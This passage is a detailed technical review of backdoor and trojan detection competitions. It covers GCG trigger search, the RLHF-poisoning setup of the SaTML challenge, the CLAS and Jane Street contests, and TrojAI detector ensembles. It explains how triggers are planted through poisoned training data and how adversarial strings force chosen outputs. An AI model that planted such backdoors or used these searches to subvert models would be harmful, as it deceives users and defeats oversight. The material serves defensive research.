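1. Start with a string of fixed length, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. Compute the loss, which is high when the target is an unlikely continuation of the string.
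3. Use the gradient to estimate, for every position, how much each token in the vocabulary would change the loss if it replaced the current one.
4. Keep the k most promising replacements for each position.
5. Draw a random sample of these single-token changes and run the model on each resulting string to get its actual loss.
6. Adopt the change with the lowest loss and return to step 3. Stop when the model outputs the target or the time runs out.

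Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, the current token's embedding was (1, 0) and the gradient there was (0.5, −2). Switching to a token at (0, 1) would change the loss by about (0 − 1) × 0.5 + (1 − 0) × (−2) = −2.5. Switching to a token at (2, 0) would raise the loss by about 0.5. These estimates assume that the loss changes linearly, but real tokens' embeddings lie far apart, so the actual change may be much smaller or in the opposite direction. Step 5 catches such errors. With 20 positions and 256 candidates for each, there are 5,120 possible changes, and the program might test 512 of them. Testing every token of a 50,000-token vocabulary at every position would take a million runs.

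The searcher has to guess the string's length, not knowing how long the planted trigger is. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024), which applies GCG to models that analyse programs, notes that a string longer than the real trigger may contain noise tokens that don't help activate the trojan.

### Recall and forcing success in 2023

Both metrics in the 2023 challenge use BLEU, a measure between 0 and 1 of how many word sequences two texts share. For one target with planted triggers Y and guesses X,

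Recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y)

where the sum runs over the planted triggers y, and the maximum is over the guesses x. Take two planted triggers and three guesses. If the guesses have BLEU scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.08 with the first trigger and 0.05, 0.15 and 0.60 with the second, recall is (0.20 + 0.60)/2 = 0.40. Only the best match for each trigger counts, so a poor guess doesn't lower recall.

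REASR is the average similarity between the target text and the model's output after each guessed trigger, so every guess that fails to force the target lowers the average. According to Maloyan and colleagues, the final score was the average of recall and REASR.

| Search method | REASR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, winning team | 0.987 | 0.167 |
| ARCA | 0.358 | 0.077 |
| GCG, published code | 0.068 | 0.109 |
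| Baseline: GBDA | 0.056 | 0.116 |
| Baseline: PEZ | 0.052 | 0.105 |
| Baseline: UAT | 0.030 | 0.131 |

The winning team made the models produce the target outputs almost every time, while the published GCG code nearly always failed. The organisers had trained the models to resist standard searches such as PEZ and GCG, so the entrants' changes to the algorithm mattered a lot.

The winner's recall was 0.167. Random sentences resembling the supplied triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because they share some word sequences with the planted triggers by chance, so the winner's score is no evidence that it recovered any planted triggers. Straznickas and colleagues say that no entrant's recall exceeded 17% and that nobody identified the planted triggers. REASR contributed 0.49 of the winner's combined score of 0.577.

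*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between the two metrics grows with model size, but does not test this.

### A better objective and better settings

GCG normally minimises the average loss over the target's tokens, which doesn't quite match the task. The evaluation always took the model's most likely next token, so one unlikely token in the target is enough to make the output diverge from it, while raising a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.99 makes no difference.

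The Confirm Labs team replaced the average with a function called mellowmax. If the tokens have losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, where each loss is −ln of the token's probability, it equals

(1/ω) ln[(1/n) Σ e^(ωℓᵢ)]

This is nearly the average loss when ω is close to 0 and nearly the largest loss when ω is large, in which case the search works mainly on the least likely token. The table compares two invented strings for a target of five tokens.

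| | Probabilities of the target's tokens | Average loss | Mellowmax, ω = 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.05 | 0.61 | 1.57 | Probably fails at the last token |
| String B | 0.52, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.65 | Outputs the whole target |

The average prefers A, while mellowmax prefers B. The team later compared the two objectives on the competition's targets, with at most 50 iterations per run, and the success rate was under an eighth with the average and over a fifth with mellowmax. Part of the gain may be specific to this challenge, because the organisers had trained the models to resist GCG with the usual objective, so any different objective might have helped.

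Tuning GCG's settings also cut the average time needed to force a target from 120 seconds to 17 on one graphics card.

Someone with a single unknown model could use both improvements if they had its weights and specific target outputs to test, such as a list of dangerous commands. But GCG can also force chosen replies from models without trojans, so finding a string that produces a command wouldn't show that anyone had planted it.

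### Starting from other triggers

Several entrants noticed that a trigger for one target was a good starting point when searching for a trigger for another, even an unrelated one. Straznickas and colleagues sometimes needed only one to three iterations to get from a known trigger to a string that forced a different target. They suspect that some internal geometry connects the trojans, but did not establish what it was.

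Suri's *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* describes finding the same property while watching GCG run. As GCG optimised a string for one target, the model often output the texts of other targets. Suri also lists his approximate combined score, in percent, after each change to the method.

| Method | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Building the string from left to right, keeping the best candidates | Under 2 |
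| GCG from the default starting string | 20 |
| GCG starting from supplied triggers for other targets | 30 |
| Stopping each run on success or after 50 iterations, with 50 runs per target instead of 20 | 41 |
| Repeated passes, adding each successful string to the pool of starting points | 56 |

The last step makes later searches easier because a run for a hard target can start from strings found for easy ones, as well as from the 200 supplied triggers. Maloyan and colleagues describe a similar system with several pools, which the program filled with the supplied triggers and then extended whenever it found a string that worked.

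By the end of these steps, Suri's strings forced the targets nearly every time, but recall was around 13%. If recall was about the same before the last step, the rise from 41 to 56 means REASR went from roughly 69% to 99%. The growing pool was very good for forcing targets, but it doesn't show progress towards finding the planted triggers.

The supplied triggers made their targets very likely, so to improve recall, Suri kept searching after the first successes and submitted the 20 strings that made each target most likely. Recall rose to about 16%, still within the range that random sentences score, and forcing success fell slightly. He finished ninth of 26 in the base track and seventh of 16 in the large track.

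Reusing triggers depends on the benchmark's design, in which a single model contained 1,000 trojans and the organisers provided 200 of the triggers. A suspect model with only one trojan would have no other triggers to start from. If a model had many trojans, a searcher could build a pool of triggers without being given any, but would still have to know or recognise the targets.

Some of the final processing was done only to suit the scoring rules and didn't help find trojans. One approach that Maloyan and colleagues describe discarded strings that stopped working when the model processed several inputs at once, which slightly changes the results of low-precision arithmetic. It also removed near-duplicates from the 20 guesses.

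### Why the planted triggers stayed hidden

The Confirm Labs team started GCG at the planted triggers to test whether the search would stay there. It would stay if a trigger forced its target better than all similar strings. In the development-phase model, it stayed at only 5.5% of the triggers. In the base track's test model, which the organisers had trained more carefully, it stayed at about 33%. Fifty steps of GCG reduced the loss by roughly 70% in the development model and 30% in the test model.

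A search for the lowest loss therefore tends to move away from the planted trigger even when it starts there. More computing time would not fix this, because a more thorough search would find strings that nobody planted with even lower loss. Straznickas et al. and Maloyan et al. both tried other objectives that might favour the planted triggers, but neither succeeded.

Researchers have recovered much shorter triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) tests two inversion methods, CSO and ML, on models with trojans that make replies longer. Both recovered a one-token trigger in every run. For a three-token trigger, CSO succeeded in 24 to 30 of 30 runs, depending on the model and dataset, and ML in 7 to 19. According to Suri, the triggers in the 2023 challenge were 5 to 40 tokens long, and at those lengths far more strings could work by accident.

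*Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues, 2025) adds a verification stage after the search. To tell real triggers from other adversarial strings, this stage rephrases the prompts without changing their meaning and perturbs the candidate strings. The paper reports promising results on TrojAI models and on chat models with poisoned safety training.

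Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for a steering vector instead of searching over tokens. This vector is a list of numbers that produces the known backdoor behaviour when added to the model's activations. They then tried to read the trigger from it. Their best method reliably recovered the trigger in toy models, but none of their methods worked in realistic ones.

The 2023 entrants failed at this part of the task despite unusually favourable conditions. Straznickas and colleagues point out that a real defender would usually lack the list of targets, the example triggers and the original model. They also note that detecting tampering is probably much easier than finding the exact trigger.

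### Universal triggers and a reward model

The SaTML organisers planted their triggers through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's replies and training favours the ones they prefer. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers simulated a dishonest annotator who adds a secret string to harmful requests and marks the harmful reply as the better one. They poisoned 25% of the training data, although earlier work had found that 5% was enough.

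All five models were derived from the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For each model, entrants submitted a string of 5 to 15 tokens, which the organisers tested on 2,300 hidden requests. The rules barred strings that contained their own instructions or always produced the same reply. An entry's score was the sum of its average ratings on the five models, and lower was better.

A program can test any candidate string with the reward model, but each test requires the chat model to write replies to many requests. The rating also has no usable gradient with respect to the string, because the replies consist of discrete tokens. Entrants therefore had to test fewer strings or find a substitute for the rating.

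The third-placed team, Cod, chose a substitute objective that has a gradient. The team took harmful replies from a poisoned model that was already public and searched for strings that made the beginnings of those replies more likely. Its program kept the five best strings, mixed and shuffled their tokens, and improved them with GCG, which contributed the most.

A defender with one chat model could train a reward model on public datasets of rated replies and use it in the same way. This only helps against trojans that turn off refusals, and the defender would have to suspect that behaviour beforehand.

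### Comparing token embeddings across models

The two leading entries narrowed the search by comparing the five models with each other. Tokens from a trigger appear unusually often in the poisoned data, so training should move their embeddings further than those of other tokens. The embedding of token i in model r is roughly

vᵢʳ = vᵢ + cᵢ + dᵢʳ

where vᵢ is its embedding in the original LLaMA-2, cᵢ the change from ordinary safety training and dᵢʳ the change from the trigger of model r. Subtracting the embedding in another model s removes the first two terms, to the extent that safety training affected both models equally, and leaves dᵢʳ − dᵢˢ.

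A large difference could come from either model's trigger. With more models, one can tell which. The distances in this table are invented.

| Token | Models 1 and 2 | Models 1 and 3 | Models 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of model 1's trigger | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Part of model 2's trigger | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Part of neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first token stands out in both comparisons that involve model 1, and the second in both that involve model 2. The winning team, TML, listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances for each pair of models and kept only those that appeared in all four lists for a given model. This left 33 to 62 candidate tokens for models 2 to 5, and 480 for model 1.

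The full vocabulary of 32,001 tokens gives about 3 × 10²² possible five-token strings. A pool of 62 tokens gives about 9 × 10⁸, and a pool of 480 gives about 3 × 10¹³. TML then ran a random search, which changes one token at a time and keeps the change if the reward falls.

This comparison requires models with a common origin, because distances between the embeddings of unrelated models would mean little. A detector that relies on the positions of weights has the same requirement.

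TML used another method for models 1 and 4, which often refused harmful requests with nearly the same message. It computed the gradient for making this message less likely and used it to restrict the search to the 1,024 most promising tokens. The method requires access to the weights and a model that refuses predictably, but no other model.

Krystof Mitka, who came second, averaged each token's distance from the other four models. Where this gave too few candidates, he either lowered the threshold or manually added fragments that completed English words, encouraged by the organisers' hint that some triggers were readable English. To order the tokens, he compared the models' internal representations of each possible sequence, which was much faster than generating and rating replies.

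### How close the SaTML entries came

Rando and colleagues give the average ratings for each model, rounded here to one decimal place.

| Entry | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
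| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
| No trigger | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

TML achieved 91% of the planted triggers' total reduction in the rating, Mitka 84% and Cod 65%. Most of the benefit of comparing embeddings seems to have come from model 5. Cod, which did not compare them, was 9.2 points behind Mitka, and 7.6 of those points came from model 5. No entry outside the top two got below −1.3 on that model. These are differences between whole entries, so they measure the value of the comparison only roughly.

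Unlike in 2023, some entrants found planted triggers. Mitka recovered model 4's trigger exactly and model 5's except for its last character. TML's string for model 5 shared the planted trigger's beginning and most of its ending, and its string for model 3 contained a fragment of the planted trigger. For model 1, where the comparison left the largest pool, neither team's string resembled the planted trigger, and no entry scored below −7.0.

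A string could also work well without resembling the planted trigger. For model 4, TML's gradient method found a string that shared no token with the planted trigger and had a lower rating, −7.1 against −5.2. Another team's string for model 4 also beat the planted trigger, with a rating of −6.0, but no entry did so on the other four models. Even random strings lowered the rating of model 1 from 2.8 to −0.5 on the validation data, so a modest fall in the rating is not evidence that a string is related to the trigger.

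The organisers consider the supplied set of related models unrealistic, because a defender is unlikely to have several copies of a model trained on different poisoned data. A defender with one suspect model could still compare it with its public base model, if they knew which one it was. But the difference would include all the changes from ordinary fine-tuning, so more harmless tokens would stand out. The high poisoning rate probably also made the trigger tokens easier to spot, and the competition did not test lower rates.

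### Later competitions

The closest successor to the 2023 challenge was a track of the Competition for LLM and Agent Safety at NeurIPS 2024. According to NeurIPS's *CLAS 2024*, entrants had to find the trigger for each given target in a model that writes code, and another track posed the same problem for AI agents. According to *MLRC-Bench* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025), each trigger for the code model had to work with any programming request, guesses were limited to ten tokens, and the metrics were again recall and REASR. The development model came with only five known pairs of trigger and target.

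VIPL (2025), the Chinese research group behind the winning entry, reports that its REASR was 12.1% higher than the runner-up's. Its method combined gradient-guided search with jailbreak techniques and membership inference, which estimates whether a text was in a model's training data. Planted triggers were in the training data, unlike most accidental ones, so this technique could help tell them apart. But VIPL doesn't report recall, so it is unclear whether membership inference helped find the planted strings.

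Zhang and colleagues also gave this task to AI agents built on models from 2024 and early 2025. The best agent closed 39.9% of the gap between the organisers' baseline and the top human entry, and the others closed between 4% and 13%. Agents have improved a lot since then, so these results are weak evidence of what current agents could do.

In 2026, the trading firm Jane Street ran a public challenge that more closely resembled a real investigation, because entrants knew neither the triggers nor the behaviours. According to the official results relayed in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, about 15 people solved a small warm-up model, three fully solved the first of the three main models, and nobody solved the other two. The warm-up trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended, and often fired on general mentions of the same subject.

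*looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* describes how one participant, after trying prompts and activations without success, found the first main model's behaviour by comparing its weights with those of the public base model, DeepSeek-V3. He computed the main directions of the difference and ranked all tokens by how strongly they aligned with those directions. A few similar tokens came near the top in three neighbouring layers. He gave the lists to another language model, which guessed what kind of input the tokens belonged to. Greedy search over tokens had not worked for him.

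This is a single case, but it shows that comparing a model with a base model can work without sibling models or a known target. The same analysis failed on the two remaining models, where the prominent tokens did not suggest any particular input.

*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* announces a smaller contest in which entrants must find the exact trigger sentence of one trojaned model hidden among decoys. The organiser tried several published scanners and reports that every one that could run on a language model missed the trojan, but the organiser has an obvious interest in making the puzzle look hard.

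## Entries that combined several detectors

Trigger inversion won TrojAI's round 13, while weight statistics won the main detection track at NeurIPS 2022, so it makes sense to use more than one method. According to Mazeika and colleagues, most of the 2022 winners used different approaches for different datasets and architectures. In TrojAI, SRI reconstructed triggers and trained classifiers on the results. After the rounds had closed, the TrojAI test team also combined the scores of different detectors to measure how much better they would have done together.

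### Choosing a detector by architecture

An entry that chooses its detector by architecture has four steps.

1. Identify the architecture from the model file, for instance from the names and shapes of its weight arrays.
2. Pass the model to the detector that worked best on labelled models of that kind.
3. Convert the result to a scale that all the detectors share.
4. Rank all the models together.

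When detectors score different groups of networks, their scores need a common scale before they are combined into one ranking. Suppose one detector gives clean networks 0.1 and trojaned ones 0.4, while another, used on a group with the same number of each, gives 0.5 and 0.9. Each separates its own group perfectly. But the first group's trojaned networks score below the second group's clean ones, so a quarter of all pairs of one clean and one trojaned network are in the wrong order, and the overall AUROC is 0.75.

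The published record only partly shows which method the winners used where. Exness's layer statistics worked well on three of the four datasets. Exness and HRI also used trigger inversion, but Mazeika and colleagues don't say on which networks. Exness may have used it on the GTSRB vision transformers, the only networks for which the paper doesn't credit the layer statistics. Or it may have used inversion only to name target labels and locate patches, two tracks in which Exness came third. The paper gives no breakdown for HRI, which won both of those tracks. The organisers calculated target-label accuracy for each dataset but published only the overall scores.

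Choosing a detector by architecture also splits up the labelled models, so each detector has fewer to train on. This did little harm in 2022, when each dataset came with 250 labelled models. In TrojAI's round 9, however, it left linear weight classification with too few training models, whereas TABDet gained from pooling three language tasks. Choosing by architecture also leaves an entry with no detector for an architecture missing from the training set.

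### TopoTrigger

Neural Cleanse and K-Arm detect trojans mainly by the size of a reconstructed trigger. SRI's TopoTrigger, which Reese and colleagues describe, measures more of the trigger's properties and uses a trained classifier to make the decision.

1. Use gradient descent to find a patch that changes the model's predictions, with a penalty on patches that consist of separate pieces.
2. Repeat the search several times, with another penalty that makes the patches differ in shape and colour.
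3. Measure each patch's shape, colour and connectedness, and how well it changes labels.
4. Give these measurements to a neural network trained on labelled models, which outputs the probability of a trojan.

To keep the patch in one piece, TopoTrigger uses persistent homology, which measures how prominent each piece is. Suppose a mask has two peaks, at 0.9 and 0.6, and drops to 0.2 between them. Lowering a cut-off from 1 and keeping the pixels above it makes the second peak appear as an island at 0.6 and join the first at 0.2, so its persistence is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The search can reduce this number gradually by flattening the second peak or filling the gap. Counting the pieces would not work, because the count jumps between whole numbers and has no useful gradient. A penalty on size would not keep the patch together either, because 20 scattered pixels are as small as a 4 × 5 block.

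Producing several candidate triggers is useful because the target label is unknown and a single search may end at a natural trojan, a weakness that nobody planted. If each search independently had a 50% chance of finding the planted trigger, at least one of three searches would find it 87.5% of the time. However, more searches also find more natural trojans in clean models, so the classifier has to distinguish these from planted ones. When Liu and colleagues replaced the trained classifier in an earlier SRI detector with a simple cut-off, the detector did little better than guessing.

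Reese and colleagues say that TopoTrigger clearly outperformed other published methods of its time on models from rounds 1 and 4, and that both penalties contributed, but they give no scores. They also report that accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in labelled models. A tenfold increase is a lot to need, since rounds 6 to 18 never supplied more than 288 labelled models.

### Gradients and confusion matrices

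SRI also trained classifiers on how a model responds to inputs with candidate triggers. One version computes the gradient with respect to the model's weights for each such input. It summarises each layer's gradients in 100-bin histograms of their values and eigenvalues, and the classifier's output doesn't depend on the order of the layers or the inputs.

Gradients can reveal a weight that matters only when the trigger is present. Suppose the score for the target label includes the term w × max(0, t − 0.5), where t measures how strongly the trigger appears and w is 5. A weight of 5 may not stand out among millions of others, but the derivative of the score with respect to w rises from 0 when t is 0 to 0.5 when t is 1. The gradient reveals the weight only if the candidate trigger is close enough to the planted one to activate the trojan.

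The other version uses confusion matrices, which record how often a model assigns objects of each class to each label. A global trigger should put objects from every class in the same column, whereas a natural weakness may only make the model mistake one class for a similar one. Renumbering the classes reorders the rows and columns in the same way but doesn't change the output of SRI's classifier.

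| Round | What the classifier received | AUC | CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Weight histograms | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 11 | Gradient histograms | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 12 | Weight histograms | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 12 | Raw weights | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 12 | Gradient histograms | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| 13 | Gradient histograms | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 13 | Confusion matrices | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Gradients worked much better than SRI's own weight histograms in rounds 11 and 12. But other teams reached an AUC of 0.99 in both rounds using only the weights, so the triggered inputs mostly made up for SRI's weak summary of the weights.

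In round 13 the gradient version did no better than guessing. Reese and colleagues suggest that the inputs may not have activated any trojan, or that the varied triggers left inconsistent traces in the gradients. If both versions used the same inputs, the confusion-matrix result favours the second explanation, because inputs that activated no trojan should have been useless to both. The confusion-matrix version's score of 0.76 was about the same as that of ICSI's layer statistics in that round and far below the 0.93 of ODSCAN, which uses no trained classifier.

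### When averaging helps

The simplest way to combine finished detectors is to average their probabilities. Whether this helps depends on whether the detectors make the same mistakes. Here are three hypothetical detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.75.

| | Truth | P | Q | R | Average of P and Q | Average of P and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Trojaned | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
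| Model 2 | Trojaned | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Model 3 | Clean | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Model 4 | Clean | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| AUROC | | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Cross-entropy | | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

Detector P wrongly ranks model 2 below model 3, and detector Q wrongly ranks model 1 below model 4. Each detector ranks the other's misranked pair correctly, and their average ranks every pair correctly. Detector R makes the same mistake as P, so averaging P and R does not correct it.

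The cross-entropy (CE) of an average is never higher than the mean of the two detectors' CEs, because

−ln[(p + q)/2] ≤ (−ln p − ln q)/2

for any probabilities p and q that the detectors give to the right answer. But it can be higher than that of the better detector, as it is for P and R.

Reese and colleagues explain the appeal of ensembles with Condorcet's jury theorem. Under this theorem, if voters are each independently right more than half the time, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict would be right 89.6% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 80% of the time if they always erred together. TrojAI's detectors were far from independent, with an average correlation between two detectors' outputs of 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round.

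### Stacking the entries of nine rounds

The test team used stacking, in which a second model learns how to combine the detectors' outputs, rather than a plain average. It used all submissions from rounds 1 to 9 with a CE below 0.44 on the test models, including several versions of the same team's detector. It combined their stored outputs instead of rerunning the detectors.

1. Put the detectors' probabilities for each hidden test model in a list.
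2. Fit a model that predicts from this list whether the hidden model is trojaned. One version used LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that can reduce a detector's coefficient to zero. The other shortened the list with principal component analysis and then fitted a support vector machine (SVM).
3. Apply the fitted combination to the detectors' outputs for the separate holdout models.

Both versions usually had excellent results on the test models, but they had learned from those models' labels, so only the holdout results, shown here as CE, allow a fair comparison.

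| Round | Detectors combined | Best single detector | LASSO | SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.383 | 0.716 | 0.414 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.293 | 0.171 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.318 | 0.247 | 0.259 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.241 | 0.152 | 0.179 |
| 6 | 7 | 0.296 | 0.343 | 0.337 |
| 7 | 14 | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.188 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.701 |
| 9 | 13 | 0.391 | 0.487 | 0.605 |

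Stacking clearly beat the best single detector in rounds 3, 4, 5 and 7, where the better of its two versions lowered the CE by 0.07 to 0.13. It made almost no difference in round 1 and did worse in the other four rounds. The final report's discussion says that stacking also won on the holdout models of round 6, but its table shows the opposite. In rounds 2 and 8, one of the two versions did worse than always answering 0.5.

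The comparison is slightly biased against stacking, because nobody could have known in advance which detector would do best on the holdout models. The detector that led on the test models of round 1 had a holdout CE of 0.281, and the leader in round 8 had 0.436. Using these figures makes the gain in round 1 larger but doesn't reverse the result in any other round.

Reese and colleagues attribute the failures to overfitting and to detectors that make similar errors. The correlations don't fit the second explanation very well. Stacking failed in round 6, which had the lowest average correlation of all nine rounds, while round 7 had one of the highest correlations and the largest gain. Correlation between outputs is also a poor measure of shared errors, since two detectors that were always right would agree perfectly. Comparing the detectors' errors on trojaned and clean models separately would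 be more informative.

The gains may also come partly from better calibration, since fitting a regression to a single overconfident detector could lower its CE. The study doesn't report results for a single-detector regression or the AUROC of the combinations, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from calibration and how much from combining detectors.

### Random forests across teams

A second study in the final report used random forests with the same detectors as before, 17 for round 3 and seven for round 6. Random forests suit these detectors because some gave only two or three different values, while others gave a different probability for nearly every model. A decision tree can also use one detector's output to override another's. In an example from round 3, the tree first checks a detector that outputs only 0.1 or 0.9. If the output is 0.1 and a second detector gives at most 0.67,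 the tree classifies the model as clean with a probability of 130/136. If the output is 0.9, a low score from a third detector can still lead the tree to classify the model as clean.

The team also looked for a small set of detectors that would do as well as the full set.

1. Calculate the distance between every two detectors as 1 − τ, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation (τ_b, which allows for ties). Two detectors that rank all the models alike have a distance of 0.
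2. Group similar detectors and keep the one with the lowest CE from each group.
3. Train forests with different numbers of groups, and choose the smallest number beyond which accuracy stops improving.
4. Remove any detector whose outputs can be shuffled among the models with little effect on accuracy.

In round 3, this procedure favoured the team with continuous outputs, so the researchers added back a detector from the team whose outputs were nearly binary. The final selection had five detectors in round 3 and four in round 6. The table gives the CE on the holdout models.

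| Detectors used | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| Forest, best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Forest, small selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
| Forest, all eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |

The forests did well even in round 6, where LASSO and the SVM had failed with the same seven detectors, so the method of combination matters as well as the choice of detectors. In round 6, combining one team's own detectors in a forest lowered the CE by only 0.016, and adding the other team's detectors lowered it by a further 0.077. In round 3, the corresponding reductions were 0.060 and 0.085. The single-team forests should also have benefited from better calibration, so the further reduction from adding the other team's detectors is good evidence that different teams' detectors complemented each other.

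The small selections were nearly as accurate as the full sets, and in round 6 they were more dependable. When the researchers refitted the forests on 1,000 random subsets of the data, the worst CE was 0.499 for the full set and 0.327 for the four selected detectors. A small selection also saves computing time, because a user has to run every detector in the ensemble on every suspect model.

The stacking study concludes that single detectors are currently more reliable, while the forest study concludes that ensembles improve detection. But the forest study didn't include rounds 2, 8 and 9, where stacking also failed, so it is unclear whether forests would have worked in those rounds.

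### Screening with weights and confirming with inversion

Reese and colleagues also proposed running two detectors in sequence as future work. A classifier trained on weights would screen all the models, and trigger inversion would examine only the suspicious ones. The screen saves time, and inversion can supply a trigger for the user to test on the model.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 downloaded models, ten are trojaned. The screen flags 90% of trojaned models and 10% of clean ones, and takes 5 seconds per model, about as long as ICSI's layer statistics took in round 12. Inversion takes 5 minutes per model and flags 90% of trojaned models and 5% of clean ones. If the two methods err independently, the expected results are as follows.

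| | Inversion on every model | Screen, then inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Models that need inversion | 1,000 | 108 |
| Computing time | 83 hours | 10 hours |
| Trojans found, out of 10 | 9.0 | 8.1 |
| False alarms | 50 | 5 |

The sequence cuts computing time by nearly 90% and false alarms by 90%, but misses about one more trojan in ten. False alarms matter a great deal when trojans are rare, because inversion alone would then flag more than five clean models for every trojaned one.

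The result depends on the quality of the screen. A cut-off low enough to lose no more than 5% of trojans at that stage also lets most clean models through if the screen is weak. The next table gives estimates of how many clean models pass, assuming that the scores of clean and trojaned models are normally distributed with the same spread.

| Screen | AUC | Clean models that still need inversion |
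|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics, rounds 12, 14 and 17 | 0.99 | 5% |
| Layer statistics, rounds 15 and 16 | 0.95 | 25% |
| Layer statistics, round 13 | 0.75 | 76% |
| Linear weight classification, round 13 | 0.52 | 94% |

In round 13, screening models with linear weight classification before inversion would have saved very little time. It might even have taken longer than running ODSCAN alone, because ICSI's pipeline needed about 11 minutes per model in that round, while ODSCAN takes only a few hundred seconds. A strict cut-off that passed only a tenth of the models on to inversion would have missed nearly nine in ten trojans.

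Averaging works because detectors make different errors, but those differences are a drawback when both detectors must catch a trojan. Any trojan that only inversion can find is missed. An attacker also needs to fool only the screen, and can sometimes do so with little loss of accuracy, as Fields and colleagues did when they hid trojans from their own final-layer test.

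## Which approaches carried over between rounds

A detector can carry over to a new round's models unchanged, or its method can carry over with retuning, which means training it again on that round's labelled models. Most of TrojAI's lasting successes needed retuning. A user with one suspicious model can't retune a detector, because that takes a set of similar models with known labels.

IARPA chose models from many domains "to explore solution generalization", but most trojan detectors handled only one kind of model. For example, an entry written for object-detection models would not run on a sentiment classifier.

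### Old detectors on new models

The test team could therefore try unchanged detectors only on closely related rounds. Reese and colleagues describe how the team took the submissions from each of rounds 2, 3 and 4, which were all image classification, ran them on the models from the other two rounds, and compared the cross-entropy (CE).

Purdue's round 2 detectors worked slightly on round 3 and poorly on round 4. Several of its round 3 detectors did well on round 2, but none did well on round 4. Some of its round 4 detectors did well on round 2 and passably on round 3. SRI's round 4 detectors, by contrast, did badly on both earlier rounds, while its round 2 and round 3 detectors had a little success on other rounds.

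Reese and colleagues consider the growing range of Purdue's detectors a success for the programme. However, by round 4 the entrants had worked with models from rounds 2 and 3, so good results on those rounds are weak evidence that a detector generalises. Running an old detector on a later round is the fairer test, and none of the leading teams' detectors from rounds 2 and 3 did well on round 4.

NIST also built such a test into the leaderboard. When round 3 opened, it automatically ran every container that teams were still sharing on the new test models, according to Kulp-McDowall, who worked on the programme. The test team later wanted to run old detectors on round 11, but those detectors couldn't load the new files because of an upgrade to PyTorch, the software library behind the models.

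The clearest successes without retuning are the Jacobian detector, which carried over from round 14 to round 16, and BAIT, which got a perfect score on a revised language-model round. In each case, the new round involved the same kind of task as the old one.

### The leading method in each round

The table lists the highest AUC on the hidden test models that Reese and colleagues or the competing teams report. An asterisk marks an average over several of one team's submissions, so the team's best entry must have scored at least as high.

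| Round | Task | Team | AUC | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | Purdue | 0.91 | Trigger inversion |
| 2 | Image classification | Purdue | 0.91 | Trigger inversion |
| 3 | Image classification | Purdue | 0.92 | Trigger inversion |
| 4 | Image classification | SRI | 0.93 | Trigger inversion with a trained classifier |
| 5 | Sentiment classification | Not named | 0.96 | Not stated |
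| 6 | Sentiment classification | Purdue | 0.94 | Trigger inversion |
| 7 | Entity recognition | Purdue | 0.92 | Trigger inversion |
| 8 | Question answering | ICSI | 0.93* | Not stated |
| 9 | Three language tasks | Purdue | 0.92 | Trigger inversion |
| 10 | Object detection | Purdue; Huster and colleagues | 0.96 | Trigger inversion; weights |
| 11 | Image classification | Huster and colleagues | 0.99 | Weights |
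| 12 | PDF malware | Purdue | 0.99 | Model responses |
| 13 | Object detection | Purdue | 0.93 | Trigger inversion |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | SRI; Huster and colleagues | 1.00 | Model responses; weights |
| 15 | Question answering | Purdue | 0.99 | Not stated |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | SRI | 1.00 | Model responses |
| 17 | Android malware | Perspecta | 1.00* | Not stated |
| 18 | Network traffic | ICSI | 0.72 | Weights |
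| cyber-network-c2-mar2024 | Network traffic | Purdue | 0.81* | Not stated |
| llm-pretrain-apr2024 | Language models | Purdue; SRI | 1.00 | Target inversion; memorisation score |
| cyber-pe-aug2024 | Windows malware | Perspecta | 0.72* | Not stated |
| rl-colorful-memory-sep2024 | Reinforcement learning | Purdue | 0.98 | Not stated |
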